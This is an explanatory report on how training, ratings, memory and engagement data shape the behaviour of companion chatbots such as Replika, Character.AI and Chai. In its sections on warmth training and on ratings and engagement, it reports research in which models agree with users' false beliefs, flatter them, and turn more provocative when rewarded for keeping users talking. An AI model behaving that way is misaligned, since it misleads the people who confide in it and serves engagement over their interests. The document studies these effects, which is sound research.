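# How training and personalisation data shape the behaviour of companion AI systems

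## What a companion AI is and where data enters it

A companion AI is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots specifically for these uses. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, gives each customer one companion that they can customise. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, is more like a publishing platform, where users write characters that anyone else on the site can talk to by default. Chai also presents its chatbots as characters with their own personalities.

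People disagree about which systems count as companion AIs, but how people use a system is a better test than how companies market it. A general assistant that someone regularly turns to for comfort or company is a companion AI too. A report by Sciences Po's DIGILAW clinic and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, uses the term only for products that companies market for a continuing relationship. Such products typically store facts about the user, mirror the user's mood, look or sound human and are available at any hour. Under that definition, ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion. But people confide in ChatGPT as well, and the same report lists a lawsuit against its developer, OpenAI, with allegations that resemble those made against Character.AI.

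Conversely, many Character.AI users wanted romantic role-play or a story to take part in more than they wanted a companion, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,468 of the platform's characters and 2,078 Reddit posts. The paper reports over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. The user count is probably the company's own and more than a year old, since BEUC cites a Character.AI blog post from February 2025 for its similar figure of about 20 million a month.

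People tell these systems private things. For the 2026 study *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, 237 Character.AI users donated their chat logs. In one log, a user treats the chatbot as a therapist and talks about depression and relationship trouble. Donors reported more self-disclosure than people who did not donate, so the sample may overrepresent users who disclose more. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues found similar openness about mental health and sexual preferences in 111 Reddit posts about Replika and their comments.

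In this report, the *developer* is the company or person who trains, adapts or operates the companion. The *owner* is the person whose companion it is, though she has only an account and some settings, not the model.

### How one reply comes about

Suppose an owner has been talking to her companion AI for some months, and one evening she types "I'm getting divorced." Most of the data that shapes the companion's reply existed long before she typed anything.

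The oldest layer comes from **pretraining**, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model is a large language model, which Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), defines as a probabilistic model that can identify the word or symbol most likely to follow a given piece of data. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Its **weights**, the numbers inside the model that turn input into output, start out more or less random. After each batch of text an automatic procedure shifts them slightly, so that the tokens which really came next become more probable. The penalty it tries to reduce, for each token, is

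$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text before it})$$

Suppose a web page contains the words "I'm getting divorced", and a half-trained model gives "divorced" a probability of 0.02 after "I'm getting" (the numbers here are invented). The penalty is 3.91. Adjusting the weights to raise the probability to 0.021 lowers the penalty to 3.86. Training repeats such small changes over trillions of tokens, and the resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, including text in which one person announces a divorce and another consoles her.

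This data comes from whoever wrote the text, and hardly any of those people had a companion AI in mind. They need not be customers of the company training the model. For example, an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers the general assistant Claude, states that the company obtains personal data from third parties to train its models. The data affects how the model behaves with every user for as long as the model stays in service.

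A companion company may not do any of this itself. Henriksen and colleagues report that Replika first ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, then moved in 2021 to a model owned by its developer, Luka. Luka now states in Replika's *Privacy Policy* that outside providers of AI models generate conversational responses. Another company therefore chooses the pretraining text for the models that produce those responses.

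**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can use the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on different text. A model fresh from pretraining might continue the owner's sentence as if it opened a novel or a post on a legal forum. After fine-tuning on thousands of conversations in which one party confides and the other sympathises, it will usually respond with sympathy. Employees, contractors, other AI models or earlier users can supply those conversations. The change stays in the weights until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Replika warns its customers that a companion can seem different after an update, and retraining or replacement is one reason why.

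**Preference training** uses people's judgements about replies. A rater might see two answers to the sentence about the divorce, one that says sorry and asks how she is, and one that explains how to file the papers. If raters keep choosing the first, the developer adjusts the weights to make replies like it more probable. Nobody can rate every possible reply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer, and use its scores in place of human ratings. Some of the preference data comes from paid raters and some from users, who rate replies through buttons in the app. This training also changes the weights, so it affects the replies every user gets.

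All three stages are over by the time the owner presses send. At that moment the app's software puts together the **context**, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. For a companion this usually means some general instructions, followed by:

- a **character description**, text that tells the model whom to play and how to speak, which the developer, another user or the owner has written;
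- **memory**, meaning notes or past conversations that the software keeps outside the weights and puts back into the context later;
- the recent messages, ending with "I'm getting divorced."

The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, adds it to the context, and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The weights do not move while this happens. In symbols, the reply is a draw from

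$$p_\theta(\text{reply} \mid c)$$

where θ stands for the weights and *c* for the context. Everyone who talks to the same model shares θ, whereas each conversation has its own *c*. Training changes θ, and so it changes the companion of every owner at once, including owners who never asked for anything to change. A new memory or a new message changes *c* for one owner. A public character on Character.AI falls somewhere between the two: when its creator edits the description, the new text enters the context of everybody who opens that character, but other characters on the same model carry on as before.

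A character description stays in the context until someone edits it, while messages stay until they drop out of the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) compares this window to human working memory. According to Replika, Luka keeps text messages for 24 months and memories for as long as the account exists, but a stored message affects a reply only if the software puts it, or something derived from it, into the context.

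### Where the sentence about the divorce can go

In the first case, the sentence stays only in the conversation. The model can draw on it for the rest of that evening, so if the owner mentions that she can't sleep, the reply can connect the two facts because both are in the context. Some weeks later, the model is the same but the sentence has dropped out of its context window, so it could produce a question about her plans for the anniversary.

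Luka, which makes Replika, sends what it calls the minimum necessary conversation data to an outside model provider, after taking steps to de-identify it. The contract bars the provider from training on the data and requires prompt deletion, with exceptions for security and legal compliance.

In the second case, the sentence becomes a memory. The software, or the owner herself, writes a line such as "is getting divorced" into a store attached to her account. Ireri calls this non-parametric memory, meaning that the information is kept in external files and not in the model. When the software retrieves the line and adds it to the context alongside what she has just typed, the anniversary question becomes much less likely. The model's weights do not change, so the line does not affect anyone else who talks to the same model. If she deletes the line, the software will no longer add the fact to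 the context unless it is also saved in another store.

That proviso matters because an owner can't always tell the first case from the second. Replika shows some memories in a tab, but it also draws on patterns from the whole conversation history, which the tab doesn't show. ChatGPT has one setting for details the owner has asked it to remember and another that lets it use information from past chats, according to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that, depending on plan and region, its memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. In principle, ChatGPT could therefore bring up a divorce because of a lawyer's letter, before the owner has mentioned it.

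In the third case the sentence enters a training set. The fullest public account of how this could happen at a companion company comes from a letter that Luka sent to the Garante in May 2023, during an investigation of Replika. Luka described two uses of what people type: "Chatbot Interaction", which was answering the same user based on their latest messages, and "Model Development", which was fine-tuning the language model under the chatbot. For fine-tuning, Luka used reactions to single replies, ratings of how satisfied the user was with a conversation, and "snippets", small parts of conversations that helped to interpret the reactions and ratings. It removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, labelled the data and tested the outcome.

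The owner types "I'm getting divorced", gets a kind reply and marks it with "love". The reaction is hard to interpret without context, so a snippet of the conversation goes with it. The filter looks for identifiers, and her sentence contains none, so it can pass through intact. If the developer then uses the reaction as a preference, training shifts the model's weights slightly towards giving similar replies to similar sentences. Her reaction will then have a very small influence on the reply the next person gets when they tell a Replika about a divorce.

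Training in this way mostly gives the model a pattern of response. The weights do not hold a retrievable record that this woman is getting divorced, although language models can reproduce some training passages word for word, especially those that occur many times. The pattern is also much harder to remove than a stored memory. Deleting a memory file removes the line from future contexts, but deleting a snippet after training does not change the weights. The developer would have to retrain the model without the snippet or try to train its influence away.

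Luka also told the Garante that it did not use users' personal data to develop its models. This is consistent with the rest of the letter only if a snippet stops being personal data once the identifiers are removed. Users at the time had little chance of working this out because, according to the regulator, the privacy policy in force on 2 February 2023 did not set out the two purposes.

Replika's current policy is more explicit, but it does not settle the third case. It states that Luka anonymises users' feedback and "small portions" of their messages to train its own safety algorithms and "enhance chatbot performance", and that the company does not use this material to train third-party language models. The wording does not make clear whether enhancing performance includes fine-tuning a model that writes replies. The question also arises for general assistants. *User Privacy and Large Language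 Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, examines the privacy policies of six US developers to establish how they use chats for training, and describes the industry as eager for new sources of high-quality data.

### Three activities that people call training

Owners, companies and sometimes researchers use "training" for activities that have little in common. Fine-tuning by the developer is training in the strict sense, because it changes the model's weights. Owners of commercial companions cannot fine-tune the model from the app.

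Rating a reply does not itself change a model's weights. It creates a record, and the developer decides how to use it. According to Luka's 2023 account, reactions to Replika's replies were shuffled and de-identified, then used to train a model that many people share, so they could hardly have taught one owner's companion in particular. Replika nonetheless presents rating as the easiest way to "teach" a companion, which suggests that each companion learns individually. Ratings may also have some individual effect, since Replika tells owners that upvoting a correctly recalled detail helps to reinforce it, though it does not explain how.

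Writing or correcting a character changes only text. Kieserman and colleagues write that Character.AI lets users "fine-tune" chatbots, but the process they describe is filling in a form. The creator must enter a name and a greeting, and can add a description, a definition and a tagline. The platform feeds these details into an underlying language model. If the owner in the example adds "when she talks about the divorce, listen and do not give legal advice" to her character's definition, the instruction can work from the next reply generated with it in the context, and it stops working when she deletes it. The same words typed into the chat are also context, but they stay there for less time. Neither method changes the model's weights, which may still lead it to act against the instruction. Kieserman and colleagues point out that what a creator writes shows how she wants the chatbot to behave,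 which may differ from how it does behave.

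## How example conversations give a companion its manner

A model already has conversational habits before it is given a character description, and developers instil most of those habits with example conversations. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model that has just been pretrained can play many characters because it can predict what each of them might say. Developers then train it to play a particular one, which for a general assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. A companion developer wants something closer to a friend, and the most direct way to get it is **supervised fine-tuning** on replies that already sound the way the developer wants.

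The data consists of pairs. The prompt is whatever the model would have in its context, and the reply is the text the developer would like it to produce. The penalty is the one used in pretraining, except that developers usually count it only over the reply:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the reply. Small gains on each token compound, so raising the probability of each of ten tokens from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the whole reply about six times as likely.

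This formula does not separate tone from content, so training makes whatever the example replies have in common more probable, whether or not the developer wanted it.

### Why one tone spreads everywhere

Suppose a model has only two ways to open a reply, a warm one ("I'm so sorry") and a dry one ("You will need to file"). A score *z* sets the probability of the warm one:

$$p(\text{warm}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + s$$

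All subjects share *b*, while each subject has its own *s*. Before training, *b* is −2.20 and every *s* is 0, so the model opens warmly 10% of the time on any subject.

Now the developer trains the model on one warm reply to a message about a divorce. The update is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is large when the warm reply was unlikely. With a step size chosen to make the effect visible, *z* rises by 0.90, half through *b* and half through *s*. The model now opens warmly 21% of the time on divorce. The rate on tax also rises, to 15%, even though the model has had no tax examples, because both topics use *b*.

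After three more warm examples, about an exam, a recipe and a lost dog, the probability of a warm opening reaches 47% on divorce and 36% on tax. Each example raises *b*, whatever its subject, and only examples about tax could teach the model to treat tax differently. A developer who wants dry answers about tax therefore has to include some in the training data.

Treating a model's tone as a single number is a simplification, but it has some basis in research. *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier work which found that directions in a model's internal activity can control character traits, and that later training can push a model along them. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport.

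### What companion developers disclose

Replika has published more than most. In an undated blog post, it describes a language model trained on more than 100 million dialogues, at first from open-source web data and later with user feedback as well. The post mentions that many companies find text on Twitter and Reddit, but it is unclear whether Replika's dialogues came from there.

The company also annotated a much smaller set by hand, made up of several hundred sample answers on subjects such as racism, sexual abuse and data privacy. It fine-tuned the model on them so that it would "stand up for itself more". Replika then compared versions of the model on users and judged that the new one worked reasonably well in short contexts. For messages about self-harm, the company preferred not to rely on generated text and had the software pick a reply from a curated collection, so a user in crisis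 may get a reply whose tone somebody chose in advance.

It is hard to tell how much of this still applies now that Luka relies on outside providers' models for Replika's replies.

Character.AI has disclosed less about its training conversations. In an August 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), the company said it had once had to pretrain its own models and then post-train them (post-training is everything after pretraining). It now saw an advantage in using more outside models and putting more resources into post-training. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* adds that the company designed its own family of models, Kaiju, for engaging conversation and efficient serving. Neither source identifies the conversations used in post-training, and Character.AI does not seem to have published them.

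Chai also discloses little about its training data. Chai Research says it trained its in-house models, which date from 2022, on "curated user feedbacks", and claims 68% better engagement than OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This phrase does not make clear whether those models learned to imitate users' conversations or learned from ratings. Chai Research offers open models and datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and has advertised a million-dollar competition for outsiders to fine-tune chat models. In a press release, Chai AI (2026) announced a cluster of more than 5,000 GPUs for post-training but did not say what the models learn from.

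Outsiders who want to know how example conversations affect a model must therefore run their own experiments on public data. A common choice is ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared. These are chats with a general assistant, so they are at best a rough stand-in for the conversations a companion company holds.

### Training five models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports the most careful of these experiments. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model's tone friendlier changes anything else, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. The number before "B" is how many billions of weights the model has.

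The researchers started with about 100,000 ShareGPT conversations and removed sexual and other unsuitable material. They sorted the rest by type of request, such as factual, technical or advice, and sampled equally from each type. Without this balance, a model might have become more creative as well as warmer, when they wanted to change only its warmth. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy, then compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

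The models' replies grew much warmer over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team tested the versions from the second pass. It measured warmth by comparing how well a text fits after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The test questions had checkable answers and covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and disinformation (part of MASK) and medicine (MedQA). The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above this average and presumably describes particular models under harder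 conditions.

The researchers created those conditions by adding sentences to the same questions. In some, the user mentioned a feeling. In others, she stated a wrong answer as her belief, which tests for **sycophancy**, meaning agreement or praise when correction or doubt is called for.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
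| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user says she feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm model says it is sorry she feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models would dismiss the idea as a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

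The result for sadness matters most for companions, because people bring their troubles to them. But expressing closeness to the model, which companion users presumably also do often, did not significantly change the gap, and neither did expressing anger or happiness.

### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether retraining had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A general loss of ability or of safety training is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in errors in the larger models. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after correcting for length.

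In the most informative control, cold training, the researchers had the replies in the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below those of the original models to 3 points above. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Retraining on these conversations is therefore not enough to produce the errors, and the style of the replies matters.

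Warmth may not have caused all the harm. Cold training changes style too, and a direct style may help a model commit to the right answer. If so, cold training could have hidden some damage that any retraining on ShareGPT would do. The study had no third group of models retrained on ChatGPT's original replies, which would have separated the effect of style from that of retraining itself. It also had no cold version of Llama-8B, the one model with signs of general damage.

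It is even less certain that these findings apply to commercial companions, because none of the five models was a companion product. The researchers note that real companion data may be more intimate than theirs, which could make the effect larger, while companies may also use more elaborate training that reduces it. Messages that combine a confession, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many companion developers to use fine-tuning similar to theirs, which is plausible, but the companies disclose too little to check this.

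### Writing a character on purpose

Warmth training changes one trait and leaves the rest of the character unspecified, whereas some developers specify the whole character. Anthropic has described such a process for Claude, which RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* summarises as very heavy on synthetic data (text written by models), with human researchers checking how each trait changes behaviour. Because companies keep the details private, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version, described in *Open Character Training*, and released the data. Their dataset is one of the few sets of examples behind a trained character that anyone can read.

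They trained eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a sycophantic one, a deliberately harmful one and a "loving" one that validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support. The loving character is the closest to a companion. Each character starts as a list of about ten handwritten first-person statements. The humorous character's list, for instance, says that it is willing to tease gently as long as the teasing stays respectful.

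A larger "teacher" model then answers a set of prompts with this list in its context, and the smaller model being trained answers the same prompts without the list. Training raises the probability that the smaller model assigns to the teacher's answers relative to its own.

The half-trained model then writes its own training texts. It answers each of ten kinds of question about itself a thousand times, including a request for a long biography covering its character and beliefs. It also holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. The model then undergoes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts. The texts contain details that the original list did not, and Maiya and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that this is why they help.

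To test how well the models kept their characters, the researchers added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and respond as its real self. A separate classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters each reply came from. Models given a character only through a system prompt (standing instructions in the context) often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The classifier identified the trained models' characters more reliably.

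A second test began with a reply from the original model, before any character training, and then asked the trained model to say more. That first reply pulled the trained model towards its old voice. Including the self-written material in training raised the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma-3-4B.

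These tests were short and used small models, whereas a companion has to keep its character for months. Still, they suggest that examples can make a character the model's default in a way that a description alone does not. Training on the loving character also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. A developer that changes its underlying model might therefore recover much of the old character by training the new model on the same examples, although the study did not test whether users would accept the result as the same companion.

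### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Maiya and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA on the loving character, which provides a first check on the warmth experiment. Llama's score barely changed, from 45.9% to 45.4%, while Gemma's rose from 43.9% to 46.6% and Qwen's fell from 54.7% to 47.4%. They play down changes of this kind, but Qwen's 7.3-point drop is several times the reported standard error. Warmth is not clearly the cause, though, because a candid character, trained to tell hard truths, lowered Qwen's score by almost as much (6.8 points) and Llama's by more than the loving character did.

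Later in the year, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added the control missing from the *Nature* study. The researchers rebuilt the ShareGPT training set at roughly ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the original replies, as the control, and separate copies on warm rewrites of those replies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three tests that both studies used in similar form.

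| Model | Training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66 | 74 | 59 |
| | Replies as they stood | 64 | 65 | 57 |
| | Warm rewrites | 60 | 65 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54 | 82 | 66 |
| | Replies as they stood | 49 | 73 | 63 |
| | Warm rewrites | 45 | 76 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | None | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| | Replies as they stood | 35 | 70 | 58 |
| | Warm rewrites | 44 | 71 | 59 |

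Every retrained model, warm or plain, did worse than its original on all three tests. The warm version scored lower than the plain one in four of the nine comparisons, higher in four, and the same in one. This suggests that most of the loss came from retraining on ShareGPT rather than from the warm style.

Other work makes that plausible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on a mathematics dataset's own worked solutions, which reason in a different style from the model's, cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.09%. Fine-tuning it on solutions it had generated itself raised accuracy to 94.62%. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), after ordinary instruction training with no attempt to make it warm, a very small model's factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak. The average loss in the warmth experiment was almost exactly the same. The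 match is a coincidence, but the result shows that losses of this size can occur without warmth training.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, where the earlier study had also found general damage. Its cold controls used models with at least 32 billion weights, and retraining models of that size did little harm unless the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues also did not test their plain-reply models with emotional messages, so the sadness result, which is the most relevant to companions, remains largely unchallenged.

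Their second dataset has only 4,803 examples, drawn from the training portions of datasets that match the skills under test. When all the replies were warm, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 kept their scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This is encouraging, but the training questions resembled the test questions, and a companion developer cannot prepare for everything an owner might ask.

Shi and colleagues used MASK to test whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Warm training on the second dataset still lowered the share of honest answers from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test has only 125 items and the warm models had scored higher than the plain ones on the ShareGPT data, but the results fit poorly with the claim that warmth is harmless.

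Varying the tone by subject helped. The tone was direct for mathematics and law, professional for medicine, firm where a user wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support. This puts the earlier tax example into practice. Models trained this way were more honest on MASK than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases, but they lost some warmth. Uniformly warm training scored higher in 17 of 18 comparisons across six measures of empathy and three models.

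Changing a newer model's instructions instead of its weights creates a similar tension. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight such models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt that put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in every model, but the models more often withheld validation from users who deserved it. On a subset of scenarios, a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models withhold deserved validation more often. Instructions may not always have this drawback. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), characters that shared one model and differed only in their descriptions sounded different, with no apparent loss of factual accuracy.

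So the trade-off appears in some models and some training sets, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The dataset with varied tones comes close to this, although its corrections are firm and not especially warm. Training on it raised the share of cases in which Llama resisted a user's opinion from 3.7% to only 9.6%, while training on warm replies to the same prompts left the share at 3.7%.

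## How ratings and engagement data change what a companion says

Example conversations give a model replies to imitate. A rating carries much less information, because it records only that somebody liked a reply or preferred it to another, not what a better reply would have been. So developers train a reward model on ratings and use it to score new replies.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out a single number, *r*. To fit it to people's choices between two replies, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things that people compare in pairs:

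$$p(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that a reply is preferred depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A gap of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring reply a 60% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a sympathetic reply to "I'm getting divorced" over a practical one. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that its scores predict such choices as well as possible, which here means scoring the sympathetic reply about 0.4 higher than the practical one. Some raters may have liked the sympathy and others the absence of legal jargon, but the calculation doesn't include their reasons. The reward model gives higher scores to whatever features the preferred replies share.

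A companion app normally shows one reply at a time, so it collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and flags rather than comparisons between replies. The developer can train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use its scores in the same way as those from a model trained on comparisons.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In the simplest use of a reward model, the chatbot writes several drafts of each reply, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the chatbot's weights.

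Suppose a user says something mistaken, 30% of the chatbot's drafts agree with her, and the reward model always scores agreement slightly higher than correction. If the chatbot writes one draft, she sees agreement 30% of the time. If it writes several and sends the one with the highest score, she sees agreement 76% of the time with four drafts and more than 99% with sixteen, however small the difference in score.

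The other use is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because otherwise training can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty and training works perfectly, the result is

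$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{reply}) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\text{reply}) \times e^{r/\beta}$$

If two replies start out equally likely and the agreeable one scores 0.4 higher, a model trained with β = 1 gives the agreeable reply 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, the model gives that reply 98% of the time. Raters who only mildly prefer agreement can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees.

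*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalises this argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It identifies a form of bias in the people who label the data and proves when it will make the learned reward favour agreement over correctness. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the covariance, across the original model's replies, between endorsing the user's view and scoring well. Roughly, training increases agreement if the replies that endorse the user's view score higher on average than the rest, and reduces it if they score lower. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also derives a correction. Among trained models no more sycophantic than the starting model, it selects the one closest to what RLHF would normally produce.

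These proofs show what training will do to a given bias. They can't show how much bias real ratings contain, or in which conversations.

### What Replika's buttons record

Users can react to a Replika's messages in six ways. The company tells them to upvote a message that made sense and that they liked, and to downvote one that made no sense, that they disliked or that felt off. A longer press on the message brings up "love", "offensive", "funny" and "meaningless". The company adds that users may have to wait a while to notice a difference.

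Users may upvote a companion's reply because it is coherent or because it pleases them. A developer who wants to reward only coherence can't separate these reasons using the votes, since a user may upvote a coherent reply because it took her side in an argument.

Replika has been more direct than most companion developers about a flaw in its own feedback system. In an undated blog post about its training data, the company warns that training on votes can make the model put likability ahead of accuracy. When users upvote replies that agree with them, the model may start agreeing too much, even with statements that users make out of anger or to manipulate it.

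Agreement doesn't always please users, though. The same post gives the example of a user who types "I'm not good enough" and gets agreement when she wanted consolation. Replika attributes this to a model that takes words at face value. A downvote would help to correct that reply, so votes can discourage some kinds of agreement and encourage others.

Replika also uses reactions to compare versions of its model. In its tests, weak versions tended to get more "meaningless" flags, and strong versions fewer "offensive" flags. Partway through a session, the app may ask users whether the conversation makes them feel happy, neutral or sad, and the company monitors the totals. At the time of the post, it planned to let users regenerate replies, which would give it data closer to comparisons between replies. As with the information about Replika's training data, some of this may be out of date.

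### Chai's experiments with engagement

Many users never rate a reply, but everyone who uses an app leaves a record of what they do. In an account of its methods, Chai Research reported more than 70 million replies a day. Users gave star ratings to about 1% of them (700,000 a day), edited 3% and regenerated 20% (14 million a day). The company also recorded 6 million conversation endings a day.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai turned users' behaviour into labels. A reply counted as good if the user sent a set number of messages after it, or if she did not regenerate it. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. A much smaller reward model, trained on these labels, chose among four drafts of each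 reply by default, so the experiments changed which drafts users saw without changing the chatbot's weights.

In the main test, Chai assigned groups of at least 10,000 new users to different reward models and followed them for thirty days. The table gives the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention here is the share of new users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Retention |
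|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The abstract reports that conversation length rose by up to 70%, which "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. The table does not support that link. The reward model behind the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the one that lengthened them most in this test had the smallest effect on retention. A developer that cares only about keeping customers would therefore have some reason not to make conversations as long as possible.

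Star ratings worked less well. About 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. The team concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking out the best ones.

Training the reward model on ten times as much behavioural data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many weights added 5. The same reward model improved a second chatbot that other people had fine-tuned, so what it had learned from users was not specific to one chatbot.

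This work dates from 2023, and GPT-J was a weak model even then, so some of the gain may have come from discarding incoherent drafts. Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they came back, but not what the selected replies were like. Their results therefore can't show whether the replies became kinder, more flattering or just easier to follow.

### What keeps people typing

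Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined chatbot replies in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, between August 2022 and January 2023, and a similar number of the chatbot's own messages. For each implicit feedback signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it, had the chatbot write twenty drafts, and kept the draft with the best score. Another language model judged whether the chosen replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Crowdworkers compared the new replies with the original chatbot's.

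| What the classifier looked for in the user's next message | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Crowdworkers' net preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Any reply at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| At least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| Positive tone, at least 5 words | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
| Joy, at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

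Rewarding replies that kept the user in the conversation made the chatbot more controversial and confrontational. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked people into replying again. Rewarding replies that drew a positive reaction had the opposite effect. These rates seem to be based on about 200 replies per reward signal, so the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is about seven replies. The halving of controversial replies when joy was rewarded is more reliable.

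A companion developer might decide to reward replies that users answer joyfully. This might teach the chatbot to steer somebody who has just announced a divorce towards happier subjects, because she is unlikely to answer joyfully, however good the reply. Pang and colleagues similarly worry that fewer controversial messages could mean less discussion of injustice or everyday misfortunes.

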